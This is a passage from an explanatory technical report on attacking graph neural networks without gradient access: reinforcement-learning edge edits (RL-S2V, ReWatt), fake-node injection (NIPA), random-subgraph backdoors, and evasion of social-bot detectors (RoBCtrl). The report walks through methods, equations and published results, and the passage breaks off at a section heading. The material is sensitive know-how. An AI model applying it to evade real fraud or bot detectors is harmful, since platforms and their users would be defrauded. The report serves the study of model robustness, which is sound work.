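# Attacks on graph learning models without gradient access: reinforcement learning, random-graph backdoors and generative models

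## What are graph models, and what does attacking one without gradients mean?

Graph learning models take a network as input, such as scientific papers linked by citations, bank customers linked by payments, or the atoms of a molecule linked by bonds. An attacker can make these models err by altering the network, sometimes by adding or deleting only a few links. Most known attacks choose those links using the model's gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as each part of the input changes. Outsiders rarely have the gradient. A fraudster facing a bank's credit model can open accounts, make payments to people with good credit and see whether a loan is approved, but can't compute the model's gradient. Attacks without gradient access start from roughly that position. In some, a program learns by trial and error which links to change. In others, the attacker plants a random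 pattern in the training data, or trains a generator that produces fake nodes or whole fake graphs.

### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge links two nodes. Two tables of numbers describe it. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of known facts per node. If the node is a paper, these might be the words that occur in it. Cora, a citation network and one of the field's standard test sets, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links, 1,433 features per paper and seven subject classes.

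A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node, a vector of numbers, by repeatedly combining it with the representations of the node's neighbours. This process goes by the name of message passing. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the version that most attack papers use as their victim, the graph convolutional network (GCN). One layer of it is

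$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the representations after $l$ layers, one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is $X$. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so that a node keeps its own information while it takes in its neighbours'. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ counts each node's edges, $\tilde{D}_{ii} = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}$, and multiplying by its inverse square root on both sides scales down the messages to and from nodes with many edges. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After two layers a node's representation depends on everything within two steps of it, so an attacker can affect a node by changing something near it instead of the node itself.

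These models have three main uses. In node classification, the model labels individual nodes. Kipf and Welling, for example, trained theirs on 20 labelled papers per class and used it to predict the subjects of other papers. In link prediction, the model predicts whether an edge between two nodes is missing from the graph or will form later. In graph classification, the model pools the representations of all the nodes into a single vector and uses it to assign one label to the whole graph, such as the function of a drug molecule.

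A toy model, simpler than a GCN, shows the weakness. Suppose it puts a node in class A when the mean of the node's own score and its neighbours' scores is 0 or more, and in class B otherwise. A node with a score of +1 has two neighbours with scores of +1 and −1, so the mean is 1/3 and the node is in class A. An attacker then links it to another node with a score of −1. The mean falls to 0, and the label is still A. Linking it to a second such node lowers the mean to −1/5 and flips the label to B, although the node itself has not changed. The flip needed both added edges, even though the first did not change the label on its own.

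### What counts as an attack

An attacker wants the model to be wrong, which is a narrower aim than wanting its answer to change. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, write the aim as

$$\max_{\tilde{G}}\; \mathbb{I}\big(f(\tilde{G}, c) \neq y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{I}(G, \tilde{G}, c) = 1,$$

where $f$ is the victim model (the trained model under attack), $G$ the original graph, $\tilde{G}$ the changed one, $c$ the node in question and $y$ its true label. For a whole-graph label, $c$ drops out. The first indicator equals 1 when the prediction is wrong. The second equals 1 when the change has left the true label as it was. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, since an attacker who rewires enough of a graph turns it into a different graph, for which a different answer is correct.

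Dai and colleagues enforce the condition in two ways. For artificial graphs labelled by the number of separate pieces they contain, an exact algorithm can count the pieces and reject any change that alters the number. Real data have no such check, so the attacker may change only a few edges, all close to the target, on the assumption that such small changes preserve the true label. The limit on changes is called the attacker's budget, and it can also cover nodes added, features set or queries made. A query is one request to the victim for a prediction.

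Attacks also differ in when they happen. An evasion attack changes the input of a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data on which the model will train. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018), a survey of more than a hundred papers, describes both with one formula, in which the attacker maximises the loss of a model whose parameters minimise the training loss on some graph $G'$. This graph is the clean one in evasion and the altered one in poisoning. Poisoning is harder to compute because every candidate change implies a new training run with a new outcome.

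A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. On graphs, the trigger is usually a small subgraph, which can even be randomly generated. The attacker attaches it to some training examples and typically gives them a false label. The trained model then misclassifies inputs that contain the trigger but performs normally on the rest, so ordinary accuracy tests give the owner little warning.

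The term "targeted attack" has two meanings. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses it for attacks on node classification that aim at a small set of chosen nodes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses it for attacks that aim to make the model predict a chosen wrong label. A success rate for targeted attacks means little unless the reader knows which meaning applies.

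### What the attacker can find out

Dai and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to the victim, from most information to least.

| Access | Their abbreviation | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| White box | WBA | Everything, including predictions and gradients |
| Score queries | PBA-C | Predictions with the model's confidence |
| Label-only queries | PBA-D | The predicted label and nothing else |
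| No queries on the attacked instance | RBA | Queries on some instances; the attack must work on others |

In the toy model, an attacker with score queries sees the mean drop from 0.33 to 0 after adding the first edge and knows to continue in that direction. An attacker with label-only queries sees "A" both before and after, so it can't tell that the edge helped. An attacker that can't query the target node at all has to apply what it learned from other nodes, such as that neighbours with negative scores are useful. Of the methods that Dai and colleagues tried, the gradient attack needs white-box access and the genetic search needs scores, while RL-S2V, their reinforcement-learning attack, can work with labels alone and can transfer to instances it has never queried.

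An attacker who cannot access the victim model's gradients can instead train a surrogate model, compute gradients on it, and use the resulting attack against the victim. This often works, but a surrogate for a node classifier usually requires the labels of the training data. Jin and colleagues call this the grey-box setting and reserve "black box" for attackers who have neither the model's parameters nor its training labels.

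These box colours are less dependable than the four levels in the table because papers use them inconsistently. Xu and colleagues use "grey box" for something else, a generator that the attacker trains with full access to the victim model and then runs without that access. Jin and colleagues' overview classes NIPA, an attack that injects fake nodes by reinforcement learning, as grey-box, while *PEANUT* (2026), a paper on a rival injection method, classes it as white-box. It is safer to classify an attack by what the attacker used.

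### Why edges make gradients awkward

Even when an attacker has the gradients, they are harder to use on graphs than on images. A pixel can become slightly brighter, and the derivative gives the effect of that small change. An edge is either present or absent, so to differentiate with respect to it, the attacker must treat it as a value that can vary between 0 and 1, then convert the fractions back into whole edges at the end.

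This goes wrong even in the toy model. Give the first added neighbour a weight $w$, so that the mean becomes $(1-w)/(3+w)$. The derivative at $w = 0$ is −4/9. Extrapolated to a whole edge, it predicts that the mean will fall from 1/3 to −1/9 and the label will flip. Actually adding the edge brings the mean to 0, and the label does not change. The prediction fails because the derivative is accurate only for infinitesimal changes in $w$, while an attacker has to add a whole edge.

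Gradients can mislead in real GNNs too, and in worse ways. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) tested for this on CoraML, a relative of the Cora network. For every node, they found several cases of two kinds of failure. In the first, changing an edge moved the loss in the opposite direction to the one the gradient indicated. In the second, two edges each moved the loss in the same direction when changed separately, but in the opposite direction when changed together. Part of the reason is that edges interact. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) points out that in a two-layer network, the state of one edge affects the gradient on another edge that shares a node with it, so a ranking of edges computed at the start can be outdated after the first change.

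Rounding can also erase a gradient step. In an example from *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), a step raises the value of an absent edge from 0 to 0.2, and rounding returns it to 0. The paper's method avoids this by letting the fractions build up and rounding only once, at the end.

Accuracy is also hard to use in a gradient attack because it counts correct answers and so changes in jumps. Attackers replace it with a smooth substitute, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that the usual choice, cross-entropy, uses attack budget on nodes that the model already gets wrong. The last problem is memory, because a graph has few edges but the gradient has an entry for every pair of nodes that could have one. PubMed, another citation network, has 19,717 nodes and 44,338 edges, but about 194 million possible pairs.

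Gradient attacks can still work well when they may change only one edge. Dai and colleagues' gradient attack, allowed to delete one edge, lowered a GCN's accuracy on the Citeseer citation network from 71.6% to 63.0%. Trying every permitted deletion lowered it only slightly further, to 62.5%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that PRBCD, the leading gradient method in their comparison, beat their genetic search in attacks on single nodes with a budget of one edge. With two or more edges, PRBCD did worse than the search, and with up to ten it failed on 16 CoraML nodes while the search failed on 2. Gradient attacks seem to be weaker when success depends on a combination of edges. If so, a gradient-free search may be useful even to an attacker who could get gradients.

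### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of choices whose value may become clear only at the end. A program called the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the long-term reward, which is the total over the whole sequence. In the attack of Dai and colleagues, the state is the target node and the graph as altered so far, and an action adds or deletes one edge. The reward is zero until the budget runs out, when it is +1 if the victim model misclassifies the target node and −1 otherwise. An agent trained on long-term reward can learn that the first added neighbour in the toy model was half of a successful pair, whereas one that judged each edge by its immediate effect on the label would have discarded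 it.

### Three meanings of "non-gradient"

Papers call attacks "non-gradient" or "gradient-free" in at least three senses.

In the loosest sense, attacking without gradients means taking no gradients from the victim model, so the attacker can still build a surrogate model and use its gradients. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), however, counts attacks through a surrogate as gradient-based, and describes them as a "transfer-based" kind of black-box attack.

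A stricter usage also excludes surrogate gradients, leaving the attacker with only queries or data. The "gradient-free" in the full name of G2A2C, a node-injection attack that learns by querying the victim, has this stricter meaning. G2A2C's agent is still a neural network trained by gradient descent, but the gradients are computed through the attacker's own network and never through a classifier.

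In the strictest sense, an attack without gradients uses no gradient descent at any stage. Random edge changes qualify, as does EvA, a genetic search by Akhondzadeh and colleagues. EvA keeps a population of candidate edge lists, scores each by the victim model's remaining accuracy, combines parts of the better ones and randomly mutates the results. It needs a great many queries, which they concede may be unrealistic in some settings. The method in *PEANUT* also avoids surrogates, learned policies and query-driven search, but it uses the nodes' final representations, which give the attacker much more information than a label would.

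Some attacks don't fit cleanly into any of these senses. Xu and colleagues describe a generator that needs the victim's gradients while it trains but nothing from the victim afterwards. Other attackers estimate a gradient by querying the victim with small changes and measuring the effect.

This report takes its grouping of reinforcement learning with generative models from a survey by Sun and colleagues, who first separate attacks on models from attacks on data. They divide attacks on models into gradient-based ones, including those that only estimate the gradient, and non-gradient ones. The non-gradient group contains reinforcement-learning methods, which pursue long-term reward, and generative models that construct adversarial samples. They class backdoors as attacks on data, in which the attacker does not target a specific model.

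The scheme is convenient, but some attacks do not fit its categories cleanly. The survey gives one attack as an example of reinforcement learning but lists it in the summary table as projected gradient descent. One of its generative examples is, by its title, an evolutionary attack. Backdoors are classified by what the attacker alters, so gradients may still have helped to design the trigger. Newer groupings overlap as well. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) sorts attacks into gradient-based, reinforcement-learning and node-injection families, but its reinforcement-learning family includes an attack that injects nodes.

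From here on, a non-gradient attack means one that does not access the victim model's gradients. The attacker may still train their own networks by gradient descent, use a surrogate model, and estimate anything they can from the victim's outputs. Planting a random subgraph in the training data therefore counts, however surveys classify it. A generator trained with the victim's gradients meets the definition only after training ends. The definition covers attackers with very unequal resources, from one who sees a few labels to one who holds the whole training set, and the absence of gradients is by itself a poor guide to how hard an attack is to carry out.

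## How does reinforcement learning choose which edges to change?

An attacker who sees only labels can't tell a useful edit from a useless one until the label flips. RL-S2V, the reinforcement-learning attack by Dai and colleagues, addresses this with an agent that attacks the victim model repeatedly, on many graphs or nodes, and gradually learns which edges tend to belong to successful attacks.

The approach comes from combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best option among a finite but very large number. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) describes the usual pattern, in which an agent builds a solution piece by piece and earns a reward based on how good the solution is. In an attack on a graph model, the pieces are edge changes, and a good solution makes the victim model make a mistake.

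### An attack of fixed length

At each step the agent adds or deletes one edge in the current graph. An edit has no effect if it breaks the rules, for instance by joining two connected components in a graph whose label is the number of components.

Every attack consists of exactly $m$ edits. If fewer are enough, the agent uses the remaining edits on dummy edges. The agent receives a reward only after the last edit, +1 if the victim model's prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right. If the attacker can see the model's confidence, it can use the model's final loss as the reward instead, which distinguishes attacks that almost changed the prediction from those that came nowhere close.

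Dai and colleagues train the agent by Q-learning. The quantity $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses perfectly from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. The value of an action is thus its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. RL-S2V sets it to 1, so a reward at the end counts in full towards the first edit. This is safe because the attack always stops after $m$ edits and the total can't grow without limit.

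Under the equation, the value of the last edit is the final reward, +1 or −1, and the value of an earlier edit is the highest value among the edits that could follow it. So an edit is worth +1 if some choice of the remaining edits makes the victim err, and −1 otherwise. A real graph has far too many possible sequences of edits to list, so a neural network estimates the values. During training, the agent tries edits, records the outcomes and adjusts the network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. After training, it takes the edit with the highest estimate. Dai and colleagues also tried an actor-critic method, which trains a policy and a value estimate together, but found Q-learning more stable.

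### Why the best first edit can look like a poor one

An invented example shows the purpose of long-term reward. An attacker is allowed two edits from three candidates, a, b and c. The victim's label flips once its loss has risen by 0.50.

| Edits made | Rise in loss | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | No |
| b | 0.10 | No |
| c | 0.10 | No |
| a and b | 0.35 | No |
| a and c | 0.35 | No |
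| b and c | 0.80 | Yes |

A greedy attacker, who always takes the edit with the largest immediate gain, starts with edit a. Adding b or c then brings the rise to only 0.35 and uses up the budget, so the attack fails.

Now compute the Q-values in the starting state $s_1$, with the reward of RL-S2V. After a, both possible second edits end in failure, so each is worth −1, and therefore

$$Q^*(s_1, a) = \max(-1, -1) = -1.$$

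After b, the agent can choose a and fail or choose c and succeed:

$$Q^*(s_1, b) = \max(-1, +1) = +1.$$

By symmetry, $Q^*(s_1, c)$ is also +1. The agent starts with b or c, whichever its network scores higher, and finishes with the other.

The discount $\gamma$ matters if the reward is the rise in loss at each step. Edit a is then worth $0.30 + 0.05\gamma$ and edit b is worth $0.10 + 0.70\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent is greedy and takes a. It prefers b once $\gamma$ exceeds 4/13 (about 0.31). At $\gamma = 1$ the values are 0.35 and 0.80, which are the final rises in loss.

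An agent has to learn these correct values, and it can only discover that b is a good start by trying b and c together at least once. With three candidates this happens quickly, but Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and so nearly seven trillion ways to choose two edits. If successes are very rare, almost every practice attack returns −1 and the agent has little to learn from.

### Choosing an edge as two nodes

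Scoring every possible edge would be expensive even for a single edit, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. RL-S2V therefore splits the choice in two. It first picks one endpoint, $i$, and then, given that endpoint, the other, $j$. Each choice has its own Q-function:

$$Q_1^*(s, i) = \max_{j} Q_2^*(s, i, j),$$

$$Q_2^*(s, i, j) = r(s, i, j) + \max_{i'} Q_1^*(s', i').$$

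The first function scores a node by the value of the best edge that includes it. The second scores the completed edge and follows the same Bellman equation as before, with the discount set to 1. On Cora, the agent computes 5,416 scores, two for each of the 2,708 nodes, whereas a direct search would score millions of pairs. However, the first function must estimate a node's value before the second scores its possible partners. If that estimate is too low, the agent never considers any of the edges that start at that node.

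The scores come from a GNN called structure2vec, the "S2V" in the attack's name. Each node starts with a vector of zeros. In every round the network adds up the vectors of the node's neighbours, multiplies the sum by a weight matrix, adds the node's own weighted features and replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\mu_v^{(k)} = \text{relu}\Big(W^{(3)} x(v) + W^{(4)} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \mu_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

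A small network then takes the candidate node's final vector and a vector for the whole state, and outputs a single number, the Q-value. When the victim model labels graphs, the state vector is the sum of all the node vectors. When it labels nodes, the state vector combines the sum of the vectors in the target node's neighbourhood with the target's own vector. The second Q-function also takes the vector of the endpoint already chosen.

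Because the scores depend on a node's features and surroundings rather than its identity, the same network can score nodes in a graph it has never seen. This lets Dai and colleagues train one pair of Q-functions on all the attacked instances together, instead of a separate pair for each.

### What one edit achieved in 2018

Dai and colleagues first attacked artificial graphs. They generated 15,000 Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which edges are placed between nodes at random, and labelled each by whether it had one, two or three separate pieces. The victim was also a structure2vec network, and the main test used 1,500 of the graphs. They counted the pieces exactly and blocked any edit that changed the true label, so every successful attack caused a real error. The table gives the victim's accuracy in four of the twelve settings.

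| Nodes per graph | Victim's message-passing rounds | No attack | One random edit | RL-S2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 2 | 93.20% | 78.73% | 42.93% |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.07% | 97.67% | 91.27% |
| 40–50 | 2 | 92.60% | 73.60% | 61.00% |
| 40–50 | 5 | 97.93% | 85.73% | 49.47% |

On the smallest graphs, three more rounds of message passing reduced a severe attack to a weak one, but on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes the deeper victim did worse under attack than the shallow one. A plausible reason is that five rounds carry information across most of a 20-node graph but much less of a 50-node one. In some successful attacks on a victim with four rounds, the agent connected two nodes that were four steps apart. Dai and colleagues took this as a sign that the victim made poor use of information from that distance.

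According to *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), which reran the experiment on the smallest graphs, the original random attack changed each graph once and queried the victim once. RL-S2V had queried the victim many times during training, on the same graphs it was then scored on. The gap between the random and RL-S2V columns therefore reflects the extra queries as well as the learning.

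The second experiment attacked a GCN on four real networks. Three were citation networks, and the fourth, Finance, covered a day of transactions on an e-commerce site, with about 2.4 million nodes for buyers, sellers and credit cards. The attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target node. There were few enough options to try them all, so Dai and colleagues could compare the agent with the best possible attack. On Cora, exhaustive search cut accuracy from 81.0% to 70.7%. RL-S2V saw only labels and cut it to 71.2%, so it found almost every deletion that worked.

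Neither experiment can show whether the agent plans, so the main argument for long-term reward was left untested. With a budget of one edit, there is no later action, so the second term of the Bellman equation disappears and $Q^*$ is just the immediate reward. In the example above, a one-edit attacker fails whatever it chooses. The citation experiment explicitly fixed the budget at one deletion, and the 2021 rerun on the artificial graphs also allowed one edit, to match the original settings. Dai and colleagues had a sensible reason, for a study of vulnerability, to restrict the budget on real data. A second deletion would have lowered accuracy to 60% or less, but nodes in these networks have few edges, and removing two of them might change the correct label.

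### Attacking what the agent could not query

In their 2018 experiments, Dai and colleagues had the trained agent attack new instances without any queries on them, to test whether it had learned something general.

RL-S2V lowered a two-round victim's accuracy from 94.67% to 44.00% on 150 new artificial graphs of the smallest size, about the same drop as on the agent's training graphs. One random edit lowered accuracy to 78.00%. Results on the real networks were more mixed. The table shows accuracy before and after RL-S2V's single deletion, with the result of exhaustive search in brackets.

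| Network | Nodes queried in training | Nodes never queried |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.60% → 62.70% (62.50%) | 72.60% → 66.00% (62.60%) |
| Cora | 81.00% → 71.20% (70.70%) | 80.20% → 75.00% (70.80%) |
| PubMed | 79.90% → 72.80% (71.80%) | 80.40% → 74.00% (71.00%) |
| Finance | 88.67% → 85.43% (85.22%) | 91.88% → 89.10% (88.88%) |

On Cora, the agent achieved 95% of the largest possible drop in accuracy when it could query the nodes and 55% when it couldn't. On Finance, it achieved about 93% either way, perhaps because it had a far larger network to learn from, although the largest possible drop there was only three percentage points. Deleting edges at random did worse in every case, lowering accuracy on Cora to 78.4%.

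Dai and colleagues conclude that the victim makes consistent mistakes, which an attacker can learn on some inputs and exploit on others. That seems right for the conditions they tested, where the new nodes belonged to the same network as the old ones, the new artificial graphs came from the same generator, and the victim was the same trained model throughout. The agent still needed a period of unrestricted access to that model, which a bank or a social platform might notice.

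### ReWatt: moving an edge

Limiting the number of edits is a crude way to keep an attack inconspicuous, because deleting a single edge can split a network in two and adding one can join unrelated regions. *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent called ReWatt that moves edges instead. In each rewiring, the agent deletes an edge between $v_1$ and $v_2$ and adds an edge between $v_1$ and $v_3$, where $v_3$ must be exactly two steps from $v_1$. In a social network, this is like dropping a friend and befriending a friend of a friend.

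The numbers of nodes and edges stay the same. So does the number of edges at $v_1$, while $v_2$ loses one and $v_3$ gains one. Ma and colleagues also argue that rewiring disturbs the graph's overall shape less, using the Laplacian matrix $L = D - A$, in which $D$ lists how many edges each node has. The eigenvalues of this matrix describe how well the graph holds together. The second smallest, for example, is larger when the graph is harder to cut into pieces. To a first approximation, adding an edge raises an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by the squared difference between the entries of its eigenvector $x_i$ at the two endpoints, and deleting an edge lowers it by the same rule. One rewiring therefore gives

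$$\Delta\lambda_i \approx (x_i[v_1] - x_i[v_3])^2 - (x_i[v_1] - x_i[v_2])^2.$$

Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change slowly from node to node. Since $v_2$ is one step from $v_1$ and $v_3$ is two steps away, both squares should be small, and they partly cancel because they have opposite signs. An edge to a distant node would produce a larger first term.

This is a reason to expect small changes, but it doesn't guarantee them, so the measurements matter more. Ma and colleagues took Reddit graphs that ReWatt had attacked successfully and compared its rewirings with the same number of ordinary edge additions and deletions. The graphs had an average of 2.6 separate pieces before any changes, 3.02 after rewiring and 5.2 after ordinary edits. Rewiring broke 20% of the graphs into more pieces, while ordinary edits broke 87%. Rewiring clearly splits graphs less often, although a defender who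 counted pieces would still catch some of it.

#### How ReWatt learns

ReWatt has access only to the victim's label and may make up to $K$ rewirings, stopping as soon as the label changes. The rewiring that changes the label earns +1, and every other rewiring earns $-1/K$. With $K = 3$, the total is 1 for success on the first rewiring, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and −1 for failure. Unlike RL-S2V's reward, this one favours early success. But a useful preparatory rewiring gets the same penalty as a wasted one, so the reward gives no more guidance than RL-S2V's about which early edits helped.

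ReWatt also learns differently. RL-S2V estimates the value of each action and takes the highest. ReWatt's network outputs probabilities, and the agent draws its action from them. It picks an edge $e$, then decides which end of the edge stays fixed as $v_1$, then picks the new neighbour:

$$p(a \mid s) = p(e \mid s)\; p(v_1 \mid e, s)\; p(v_3 \mid v_1, e, s).$$

Training uses policy gradients. After each practice attack, an update makes actions that led to a high total reward more probable and other actions less probable. The gradients run through the attacker's own network, a two-layer GCN with small networks on top. The victim, a three-layer GCN, supplies only labels.

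Ma and colleagues tested ReWatt on three collections of social networks, two from Reddit and one from film data (IMDB-MULTI). They left out molecules because a rewired molecule may be chemically impossible. They trained the agent on one set of graphs and tested it on another. Each rewiring deletes one edge and adds another, so they allowed RL-S2V two edits for every rewiring. The table gives the share of test graphs whose predicted label changed.

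| Data | Attack | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | ReWatt | 14.4% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| | RL-S2V | 9.46% | 18.5% | 21.1% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | ReWatt | 8.99% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| | RL-S2V | 4.49% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| IMDB-MULTI | ReWatt | 23.0% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| | RL-S2V | 2.00% | 6.00% | 3.33% |

ReWatt and RL-S2V perform similarly on the Reddit data. The REDDIT-MULTI-5K test set held only about a hundred graphs, so one graph changes the result by about one percentage point. On the IMDB data, RL-S2V missed successful attacks that ReWatt found, although it could reproduce any single rewiring with one deletion and one addition. ReWatt's smaller set of possible actions probably made the search easier, and its different training method may also have helped.

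When Ma and colleagues set the budget at up to 3% of a graph's edges, ReWatt changed 38.7% of predicted labels on REDDIT-MULTI-12K. Random rewiring with the same number of steps changed 9.45%. A version of ReWatt that could connect $v_1$ to any node reached 42.8%, so the restriction to nearby nodes lowered the rate by about four points. Replacing the penalty of $-1/K$ with a fixed $-0.5$ per step lowered ReWatt's rate to 31.1%. All these figures count a changed prediction as a success even if the original prediction was wrong, so they are hard to compare with the drops in accuracy reported for RL-S2V.

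### Do the agents plan?

Success rates that rise with the budget don't show that the attacker plans ahead, because a greedy attacker also benefits from more edits. A comparison with a greedy search using the same number of queries would test this directly, but Ma and colleagues compared ReWatt only with random attacks, RL-S2V and its own variants. On IMDB-MULTI, nearly all of ReWatt's successes needed only one rewiring, so planning could have made little difference there.

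The evidence suggests that RL-S2V plans poorly. An agent that plans well should never do worse with a larger budget, because it can waste the extra edits. On IMDB-MULTI, RL-S2V's success rate fell from 6.00% with four edits to 3.33% with six. *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports the same weakness when RL-S2V was trained to add edges to attack a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On ENZYMES, a collection of protein graphs, the GAT's accuracy was 65.83% without an attack. RL-S2V lowered it to 53.75% with one edge, 52.08% with two and 51.46% with three. Adding edges at random lowered it only to 60.04% with one edge, but to 45.79% with three, which was a stronger attack than RL-S2V's.

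Extra edits did help against a GCN on Mutagenicity, a set of molecules. RL-S2V's third edge lowered accuracy from 69.50% to 63.75%, and the agent outperformed random additions throughout. Zhang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, so they had less reason than RL-S2V's inventors to tune it well. Still, two groups found that extra edits sometimes don't help RL-S2V, and in the example of a, b and c the benefit of long-term reward came entirely from the second edit.

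Zhang and colleagues suspect that Q-learning handles long sequences of actions poorly. The design of RL-S2V may contribute, because it uses the same two networks at every step and gives them the altered graph without the number of edits left. The value of an edit depends on that number. In the example, b is worth +1 as the first of two edits and −1 as the only one. Because of this dependence, an attacker who wants to make three edits instead of two also has to train the agent again.

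Another of their experiments shows how such results can mislead. They attacked a GCN that classifies artificial graphs by whether they contain a pentagon or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. One edge chosen by RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 99.63% to 50.00%. But in some of these attacks the agent had added an edge across the pentagon, which turns it into a house, so the GCN's new prediction of "house" was arguably correct. An agent rewarded for changing predictions can learn to change the graph's true class unless the attack includes a check on the true label, like the one Dai and colleagues had for their artificial graphs.

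### Newer edge-changing agents

Later work has mostly applied the idea to other kinds of graph. *Top K Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Attacks on Heterogeneous Graph Node Classification* (Gao and Xiao, 2024) combines reinforcement learning with a Top-K algorithm to attack graphs that have several types of node and edge. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks a GNN that detects errors in a quantum computer, and its agent flips measurement bits instead of edges. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the GNN's predicted probability of an error, so the attacker needs score queries. Without a discount, these rewards add up to the total change over the attack, so the agent gets feedback at every step while still optimizing the final result.

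*Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (Li, Pang and Wang, 2024) attacks models that predict the next links in a network from a series of earlier snapshots. Each action adds one edge and deletes another in every snapshot. The reward depends on how far the action lowers the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links that the model predicts. An earlier reinforcement-learning attack on such models needed millions of queries. To use far fewer, Li and colleagues train one agent on several instances at once and pool its experience.

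They also drop the future term from the Bellman equation and set $Q(S,a) = r(S,a)$, arguing that the order of the edits does not affect the final graph. That is true, but it doesn't justify dropping the term. In the example, b then c gives the same graph as c then b, yet an agent that looks only at immediate reward starts with a and uses half its budget on it. This agent learns a greedy rule, though perhaps a good one. An attacker who acts before the links form also can't compute the reward, because the F1 score depends on which links will really form.

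*RoBCtrl* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attacks GNNs that detect automated accounts, or bots, on social networks. A bot operator can't delete a friendship between two strangers and may be able to act only through accounts it controls, so RoBCtrl adds edges that start from those accounts. It sorts the accounts by influence and budget and gives each category its own agent. The agents learn together how to connect their accounts. To save time, RoBCtrl groups similar states and treats each group as one state.

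Yang and colleagues report that this degrades the detectors. They also warn that a platform can suspend an account it sees probing its detector, which makes long practice against the live system risky. RoBCtrl uses new accounts as well as existing ones. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data, produces new bot profiles by slightly altering real ones, and the agents then choose whom the new accounts should befriend.

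## How does reinforcement learning attack by adding fake nodes?

RoBCtrl's new bot accounts are an example of node injection, in which the attacker adds nodes with chosen features and edges without changing the existing nodes or edges. Adding a node is easier than deleting a friendship between two strangers, because the attacker only has to sign up instead of breaking into the platform's database or persuading one of the strangers to end the friendship. In *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Sun, Wang and colleagues give the example of the payment platform Alipay, where a model might rate each user's financial risk. An attacker can register accounts, invent profiles and send friend requests to real users, some of whom will accept.

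The experiments below assume that every edge the attacker requests is created. That is reasonable for a citation network, where a paper can cite any other paper, but optimistic for a social network, where the other person has to agree and not everyone will.

Adding a fake node also involves decisions that an edge attack doesn't. The attacker must choose the node's features as well as its links, and in a poisoning attack perhaps its label too. The attacks in this section differ mainly in which of these choices the agent learns to make.

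### NIPA: learning the links and the labels

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced NIPA, a poisoning attack in which the attacker adds fake nodes before the owner trains a classifier. The attacker wants to reduce the classifier's overall accuracy on the unlabelled real nodes. The fake nodes start with random labels and no edges. At each step, the agent picks a fake node, links it to another real or fake node, and sets the label of the node it picked. It stops when it has used up its budget of edges.

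NIPA learns by Q-learning, like RL-S2V, and splits the action in a similar way. It has three linked Q-networks instead of two:

$$Q^{(1)}(s, a^{(1)}), \qquad Q^{(2)}(s, a^{(1)}, a^{(2)}), \qquad Q^{(3)}(s, a^{(1)}, a^{(3)}).$$

The first network scores each fake node $a^{(1)}$ given the current graph and labels $s$. The second scores each possible partner $a^{(2)}$ for that node. The third scores each possible label $a^{(3)}$ for the fake node, and its scores don't depend on the partner. The version of Cora-ML in these experiments has 2,810 papers in seven classes, so an attacker who adds 10% more nodes has 281 fake nodes and 3,091 nodes in all. Scoring every combination of fake node, partner and label would require computing about 6.1 million values per step, while the three networks compute only 3,379.

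#### A reward from a simulated classifier

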